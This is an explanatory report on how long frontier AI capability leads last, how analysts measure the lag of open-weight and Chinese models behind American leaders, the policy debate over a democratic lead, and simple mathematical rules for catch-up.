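# How long frontier AI leads last, and how fast followers catch up

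## What is a frontier lead, and who are the fast followers?

The frontier is the highest capability that any artificial intelligence (AI) model has reached at a given date. A frontier lead is the time by which the developer of the most capable model is ahead of a rival. If one company's model reaches a level of ability in January and a competitor's model reaches it in May, the first company had a four-month lead. A fast follower is a developer that soon reaches the leader's earlier level, at lower cost or risk, by using what the leader has shown or released.

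The models in this report are large language models, which read and write text and, by 2026, also write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Building the best one takes a lot of money and hardware, but competitors have tended to match each new leader within months.

### How developers make a model, and how outsiders use it

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers (trillions in the largest models) that training adjusts. It takes in and produces text as tokens, chunks that average roughly three-quarters of an English word.

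Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of text and code through the model. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason as by-products, because they all help with prediction.

The pretrained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer then post-trains it. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then usually applies reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or a simple check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This training has taught models to write a reasoning trace, the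 intermediate text before the final answer. A rival who obtains such traces can learn much more from these worked solutions than from the answers alone.

All this uses compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Compute for running models has become important too, and part of what looks like a better model can be higher spending on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, scores 35 on one well-known index at its low effort setting and 58 at its maximum, which costs ten times as much per task.

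Most developers at the frontier keep their models closed, which means customers can see what a model writes but not its weights. Customers use a closed model through the developer's products or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. API customers pay by the token. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

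Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Amazon (2026), announcing its open-weight model Ergo, said customers like the control this gives them, since they can keep the model on their own machines and adapt it using their company's data. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Some models are sold as a paid service first and become open-weight later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices, and promised to release the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which it did.

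### Who leads in December 2026

Models can be ranked by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source software projects, and graders judge whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change. An index combines several benchmarks into one number. The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines nine, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Private questions or answers account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for a model to score well by having seen the test in training.

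In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on that index, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had ranked first on October 28, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but Anthropic and OpenAI both passed it within three weeks. The public frontier counts only models that outsiders can use. Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, so whether it ever led the public frontier depends on how strictly "public" is defined.

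Which model leads also depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee at the research group Epoch AI, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but three points behind on software engineering alone. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. "The leader" therefore means three American companies that keep overtaking one another.

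The developers of open-weight models are behind them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He adds that the real gap may be longer, because the closed-model labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Other Chinese followers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society paper, Graylin says they put far more effort into fighting each other than into coordinating against the United States.

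A developer is a "fast follower" only to the extent that it used something the leader had shown or released. Coming second does not prove that it did, because a developer with good researchers and enough chips might have reached the same result alone. In any particular case, people argue mainly about how much the follower used.

### Months, points and resources

People use the word "lead" for three quantities, and one can grow while another shrinks. The first is the number of months the follower takes to reach the leader's level. The second is the capability gap, which is the difference between their scores on a single date, measured in index points. The third is an advantage in resources such as chips, money and staff, which affects what a developer could build but doesn't show for certain what it has built.

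When the pace of progress changes, a lead can grow or shrink in points while staying the same in months. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path four months late. The leader starts at 100 points and gains one point a month for eight months, then three points a month. The lead stays at four months but grows from four points to 12.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lead in months | Gap in points |
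|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 108 | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 120 | 108 | 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 132 | 120 | 4 | 12 |

The follower is still the same number of months behind, but the gap in points has tripled. A headline that the gap is "widening" may therefore mean only that everyone has sped up. In general, the gap in points equals the lead in months times the leader's average monthly gain over that period. Epoch AI reports an average open-weight gap of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026, which implies that the frontier was rising by about two points a month.

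Another weakness of points is that they depend on how the scale is designed. On October 23, 2026, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version, and the gap grew from three points to twelve because the same two models, unchanged, now scored 46 and 58.

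Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027. The same paper puts American models "at least several months" ahead. An estimated twenty-five-fold advantage in chip production therefore coincides with a fairly short lead in models. Part of the reason is that Chinese labs also use smuggled American chips and rent others in data centers abroad, according to Anthropic. But even if the American advantage in computing power were much smaller than the Huawei figures suggest, the short lead in models would still need some further explanation.

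### How followers catch up, and why the timing matters

Followers can catch up in four ways. They can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. They can read the methods that the leader and other researchers publish. They can hire or talk to people who know how the leader built its model. They can also wait for costs to fall. For example, according to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

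While its lead lasts, the company in front can charge for something nobody else sells. Graylin writes that the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. A leader in that position has to keep improving its models or cut its prices.

For everyone else, a frontier lead is the time between a capability existing in one place and existing in many. In software security, that time helps defenders only while attackers lack similar tools. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, before anyone else. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By late October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could turn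 Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser.

### The case for a democratic lead

Some people want the leader to use its time for more than selling and patching. They propose that democracies get far enough ahead of China that they can be cautious, and then negotiate from a stronger position.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that a large lead gives a country time to make its AI safe. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very fast. During this period, he thinks, the leader may need to pause for six months to make sure its systems are safe, or move much of its compute from making models stronger to making them safe. He thinks a country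 two years ahead can do that, but one only two months ahead will not dare. He has little hope for a treaty between equals, because each side has too much to gain by cheating when a few months could decide everything. He therefore wants the United States to secure its lead first, then offer China a deal once China can see that it will lose. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

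Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy" and presented it as his current guess. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the civilian benefits to any country that joined, until the holdouts found joining better than competing. He thought even a temporary advantage could be enough.

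By May 2026, Anthropic had said it wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It believes the country can get this lead by closing the loopholes in its chip controls and stopping Chinese labs from distilling American models. Its paper argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to discuss safety with a country that is well ahead.

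These leads are between countries, but the pressure to hurry falls on companies. A two-year American lead over China would give Anthropic no room to pause if OpenAI were three weeks behind, which is roughly the case. The American labs would use the time for safety only if they agreed among themselves to do so or the government made them.

### The case that a lead buys little

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole plan in *The AGI Entente Delusion* because he considers it contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, thinks that rivals will copy whatever the leader builds and that the leader will never reach a point where copying stops working. By his figures, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls.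 He argues that even the Mythos advantage in security was brief, because OpenAI soon had a publicly available model that did about as well.

He also doubts that an army could use a short lead. American military certification can take more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran relied on a 20-month-old Claude model. If so, a lead of two or three months would be gone long before the military could benefit from it. He would rather the United States concentrate on spreading AI through its economy and start talks with China on shared dangers.

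The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Situational Awareness is, if anything, gloomier about copying: it holds that the key algorithms could be passed to a rival in a one-hour call, and that China could easily steal them. Aschenbrenner concludes that the labs must tighten their security, while Graylin concludes that security will not stop the copying. They also interpret the narrow gap differently. Graylin takes it as evidence that the controls failed, while Anthropic sees it as the result of smuggling and distillation when nobody enforces the controls. The trend alone cannot settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict it.

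Graylin's best historical example is America's nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years, but that is twice as long as Aschenbrenner asks for. The example is a strong objection to anyone who expects permanent dominance. To answer someone who wants only a limited period in which to be careful, Graylin would have to show that the period would be too short to use, and he allows that some export controls could still gain time in a direct conflict.

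## How long are the leads today, and how are they measured?

Estimates made in 2026 put followers from about six weeks to ten months behind. Raschka's figure of three months for the best open-weight model is toward the lower end. Nearly all the estimates use the same simple method, and the results differ because of differences in the tests, the groups of models compared and the handling of near-ties. The three American leaders overtake one another within weeks, so most of the careful measurement concerns followers that are open-weight or Chinese models.

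### Counting back to the leader

The standard way to measure a lag is to take the follower's score on a test or an index, find the first day a leading model scored at least as high, and count the days since.

Raschka did this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, because the tests in the company's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to reach that level, on September 1, 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days.

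By December 3, the lag, counted from September 1, had grown by 29 days to 93 because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi in the meantime. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops. A follower's lag on launch day is therefore shorter than its lag on an average day. If a follower launches a new best model every *T* months, and each one is *L* months behind at launch, its average lag is *L* + *T*/2. For example, a follower that launches every four months, always two months behind, is four months behind on average.

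The lag also depends on which launch date is used. Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23, which gives a lag of 52 days. That date suits someone who only wants to pay for the model's answers, but November 4 is the better date for someone who wants to run the model privately or worries about what others will do with it.

Models come out weeks or months apart, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), describes three ways to measure the lag in that case. Counting from the leader's model that scored just below the follower overstates the lag, and counting from the one just above understates it. Fitting a smooth trend line to each side's releases avoids that choice but hides any sudden change of pace. Raschka counts from the model that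 scored at or above the follower, which gives the shorter lag.

A policymaker who hears "three months behind" probably wants to know how long followers will take to match what the leader has today. The look-back lag measures how long ago the leader had what followers have now. The two figures are the same if both sides keep moving at a steady pace. They differ when the leader makes a sudden jump, because the jump doesn't affect the look-back lag until a follower has caught up that far.

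In July 2026 scaling01 forecast when Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. By the backward-looking measure, the best Chinese model was then about five months behind. Extending Moonshot's trend line on the ECI gave a date of December 23, a wait of 8.6 months, with a likely range from early November to late February. Moonshot may have caught up slightly earlier than that date. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November 4, and scaling01 estimates that Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are only a point apart on the ECI. This is a rough check, because the forecast was for the ECI and not Raschka's index.

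### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark separates models only for a while, because nearly all of them fail it at first and nearly all pass it later. Epoch AI's ECI combines many benchmarks to track the frontier over years. It uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two: its difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope, which is how steeply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

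score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. In an example scaling01 gives from Anthropic's own version of the index, the fitted numbers predict a score slightly below 50% for Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Its actual score was 50.4%.

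Models can be compared without all taking the same tests. If some models took tests A and B, and others took B and C, the results on B show how hard A is relative to C. Epoch AI can therefore place the original GPT-4 (March 2023, 126 points) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026, 159 points) on one scale, even though a test that challenges GPT-5.5 Pro would be far too hard for GPT-4.

The S-curve also helps with saturated tests, on which the best models get almost everything right. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a 2025 mathematics competition. It scored 96%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer were about four times as high (99 to 1 versus 24 to 1), which on the curve is the same distance as from 50% to 80%. An index that averages raw percentages would barely reflect this difference. The result is still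 imprecise, because three percentage points is only one or two questions on an exam with a few dozen.

The resulting scores are quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scores almost exactly at the top of that range. The ECI also treats ability as one quantity, so if a model is excellent at coding but mediocre at mathematics, its score doesn't accurately describe its ability in either.

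### The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and by an average of 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it estimated that the average gap since January was four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points.

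The small increase between the two estimates may not mean that the lead grew, because Epoch also changed its method. For the first estimate, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open one to reach each level of capability. For the second, it measured the lead on every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, looking back from the best open-weight model available that day. A daily average includes the waiting time between releases, so it would be higher even if nothing else had changed.

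The rule for counting near-ties matters more. In October 2025, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, because the difference was not statistically significant. For the later estimate, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, which makes followers appear closer. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. This defensible change of rule moved the estimate by two months, more than the half-month difference between the two reports.

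Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models were behind by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

The average lag is seven months for Chinese models and 3.5 months for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The averages differ partly because the open-weight group also includes American models, and for a time Meta's Llama was the best open-weight model. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model when it came out in July 2024. Different rules for ties and averages probably account for some of the remaining difference.

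Since then, Chinese companies have taken the open-weight lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so on Raschka's index China was at most 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. Without the Chinese models, the open-weight lag would have been much longer, since Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo at 177 days.

### One model, many lags

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came out on July 16, 2026. Within about a week, people could find support for almost any view of China's position.

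Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on rankings from Arena, a company that evaluates models. The Chinese model K3 ranked first in front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lag on this measure was zero. Until then, Axios noted, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. Developers vote on the front-end results without knowing which model produced them, so the ranking measures their preferences.

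scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index. On the ECI, using a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines gave longer lags on both indexes, 2.9 and 6.1 months. And on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics, K3 was still below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old.

K3 did worst on hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lead in months.

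scaling01 considers the ECI the better guide because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time, with weights that people had picked by hand. That is a good argument if the question is general ability. A company that wants a model for agent tasks and short coding problems may reasonably care more about the six-week figure.

Moonshot's own list of results is a less reliable guide to the lag. Of the 35 benchmarks listed, 24 test vision or agent work, and none tests cybersecurity or very long documents. K3 beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but Fable 5 on only 12.

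### Tests that developers can prepare for

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much better in general. They may train on very similar tasks, or fail to remove the test's questions from the training data. This is harder to do when the test's questions are kept private.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong by Håvard Tveit Ihle and others, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on eight private and nine public benchmarks. The study sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such measurements,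 the study estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC-AGI puzzles count as private, but testers send them to closed models through the developers' own APIs, where they could leak. Each of these issues would make the private lag look longer than it is. The private tests also cover somewhat different subjects from the public ones. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, and reasoning is the category with the longest lag.

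CAISI has cleaner evidence because it compared a single model's results on two sets of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to make sure it was running the model properly.

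| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

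CAISI combines the results using a simpler version of the ECI formula, in which each question has its own difficulty but not its own slope. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

Tuning to public tests is probably not the whole explanation. CAISI built the hacking benchmark from challenges on a university's platform, and DeepSeek's model did badly on it too. Most of the tests where the two models score similarly are ones both have nearly mastered, so part of the jump from two months to eight comes from using harder tests.

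CAISI's weighting also affects the result, because it gives five subjects equal weight, and two of DeepSeek's weakest, hacking and abstract reasoning, are each measured by a single test in this evaluation. CAISI also has a stake in the result, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as serving American leadership in AI. But Ihle and his co-authors found a similar lag on private tests with different data, so national bias probably doesn't explain most of it. Epoch AI also warns that its four-month figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

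In November 2025, CAISI had similarly found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

*How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag may be longer for ordinary work than on any of these tests, because large closed labs have more business customers, more varied data and less need to impress with benchmark scores. Nobody has yet measured the lag on a broad sample of real jobs.

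### Hacking and long tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. On these, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer simulations of this kind. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

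Both comparison models came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Defenders therefore can't infer from the four-to-seven-month figure how long they have before an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, and AISI warns against using it to predict this. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI. That is consistent with followers struggling to match the April jump, but it is weak evidence of a change because the two institutes used different tests. Epoch found a similar lag of about seven months in a very different skill, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

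The research group METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trend lines to METR's data and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. In its fit, the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as the best open one can. If the closed model's horizon is 12 hours, the open model's is about seven.

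Mozilla has long advocated open software and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's four months. However, METR has tested few Chinese models, so the open-weight trend line is based on little data.

### Models the public cannot use

All these methods measure a lead from when outsiders can first use or test the leader's model. The developer may have held the model back for months before then, for reasons that include safety testing and commercial secrecy.

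According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. When Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, Ergo was about six months (175 days) behind Fable 5's release and about nine months (280 days) behind the date Anthropic's employees got access to Mythos Preview. The nine-month figure assumes that the February version was already as good as the one Anthropic announced in April, which scaling01 says is uncertain.

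Followers also have models in-house before they release them, so the correction can go either way:

private lag = public lag + (leader's holding time − follower's holding time).

If Moonshot and Anthropic both hold a model for two months before release, the private lag equals the public one. scaling01 thinks American labs hold theirs longer because they do more safety testing, and guesses that this could add about a month. Outsiders know very little about how long followers hold their models. The public figures probably understate the leading labs' in-house lead, but nobody can say by how much. The public release date is usually the one that matters to customers and to defenders worried about models that anyone can download.

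### Current estimates

The table lists the main estimates, newest first. Open-weight models are compared with closed ones, and Chinese models with American ones.

| Measure | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | December 2026 | Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |
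| Cyber ECI (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | Open-weight | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | Open-weight | About 7 months |
| Task length (Mozilla, METR data) | September 2026 | Open-weight | About 4.4 months |
| Intelligence Index (scaling01) | July 2026 | Chinese, Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| ECI, preliminary score (scaling01) | July 2026 | Chinese, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
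| Hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | Open-weight | 4–7 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | Open-weight | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Tests in five subjects (CAISI) | May 2026 | Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's chosen tests (CAISI) | May 2026 | Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | Open-weight | 8–10 months |
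| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | Open-weight | 4–6 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | Chinese | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January 2023–October 2025 | Open-weight | 3.5 months on average |

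## Do leads shrink over time, and do they have a half-life?

Leads in AI have not shrunk steadily. On the ECI, the gap between American and Chinese models fell sharply from late 2023 to early 2025, grew again in the second half of 2025, and narrowed in July 2026 when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Researchers disagree about whether followers catch up faster now than they did two years ago. The answer depends largely on which tests they use and when they start measuring.

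### The gap since 2023

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, puts the gap at about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. SCSP estimated these figures by eye from an Epoch AI chart, but the scores Epoch AI published with the chart give nearly the same gaps. The table adds some dates in between and a last row from Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores.

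| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 6, 2023 | GPT-4, 125.8 | Baichuan2-13B, 100.2 | 26 |
| September 28, 2023 | GPT-4, 125.8 | Qwen-14B, 111.8 | 14 |
| May 7, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.2 | DeepSeek-V2, 125.5 | 2 |
| January 20, 2025 | o1, 142.3 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | 3 |
| July 25, 2025 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B, 145.3 | 2 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 9 |
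| Mid-June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.2 | 8 |

The starting gap of 26 points is fragile. It applies to about three weeks in September 2023, before Alibaba released Qwen-14B and cut the gap almost in half. It also depends on the score of one small Baichuan model, which could be anywhere from 79 to 108.

The two-point gap of May 2024 is misleading in a different way. DeepSeek-V2 had only just caught up with GPT-4, which was 14 months old, and the gap was small because the American frontier had hardly moved in that time. OpenAI had spent the period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Later in May, Google released a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that scored 132.3, and the gap widened to seven points.

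Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the faster pace, the average Chinese lag of seven months comes to almost nine points. The wider gap in November 2025 is therefore about what one would expect if followers were still the usual seven months behind.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap to five points, based on scores cited by SCSP of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for K3. Axios expected the next American models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, to widen it again somewhat.

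It is hard to say how the ECI gap has changed since then. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the frontier at 174, but the difference between that and K3's 158 isn't a reliable measure of the gap, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests and switched to a new statistical method on November 4, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-4 has 122 points instead of 126 on Globaia's chart.

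### Why researchers find different trends

Four analyses from mid-2026 ask how the open-weight lag has changed, and they give four answers.

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models' lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds instead that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. The two DeepSeek models came out less than four weeks apart, so whether the lag appears to grow or shrink depends on which one the trend starts from.

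The choice of tests explains more of the disagreement. yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index and scored old models on its current set of tests, many of which involve coding and agent work. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, also started from that index but repeated the calculation on 18 individual benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. On coding, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two months behind. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag grew moderately. The average lag across all 18 was flat, at just under five months. So followers have caught up a lot in coding, and an index with many coding tests makes it look as if they have caught up in general.

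Cloutier and colleagues think a single trend line is the wrong way to describe the gap, because it moves in cycles. A frontier lab makes an advance, then the others work out what it did, copy it and catch up. They count three eras and use different benchmarks for each. In the first, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. In the second, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, which is about agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

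There are only three data points, and the last is debatable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, the lead fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of much less than half.

The leaders were also releasing models more often. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between frontier releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each era's catch-up time by its release interval gives 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Followers have taken between two and three of the leader's releases to catch up in every era, so by this measure they have not gained on the leaders, although everyone now releases models more often.

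### Two rules for catching up

Two simple rules could produce a lag like this. Under the **fixed-delay rule**, the follower repeats the leader's path a set number of months later. If *L*(*t*) is the leader's score at time *t* and the delay is *D* months, the follower's score is

*F*(*t*) = *L*(*t* − *D*).

The lag would be roughly constant if catching up always took the same steps: see what the leader has done, work out how, then train a model. If the leader gains *v* points a month and the follower is *D* months behind, the gap is *v* × *D* points.

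Under the **fixed-share rule**, the follower closes a share *k* of the gap every month. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and improves quickly, while one that is close has little left to copy. The leader adds *v* points to the gap each month and the follower removes *k* times the gap, so the gap *G* changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = *v* − *kG*.

The gap settles where the two effects cancel, at *v*/*k*. From a wider gap the follower gains ground, and from a narrower one the leader pulls away. If the leader stops improving, *v* is zero and the gap decays exponentially:

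*G*(*t*) = *G*(0) × e^(−*kt*).

If the leader stopped improving, the capability gap would halve every ln 2/*k* months, which is the half-life of a lead.

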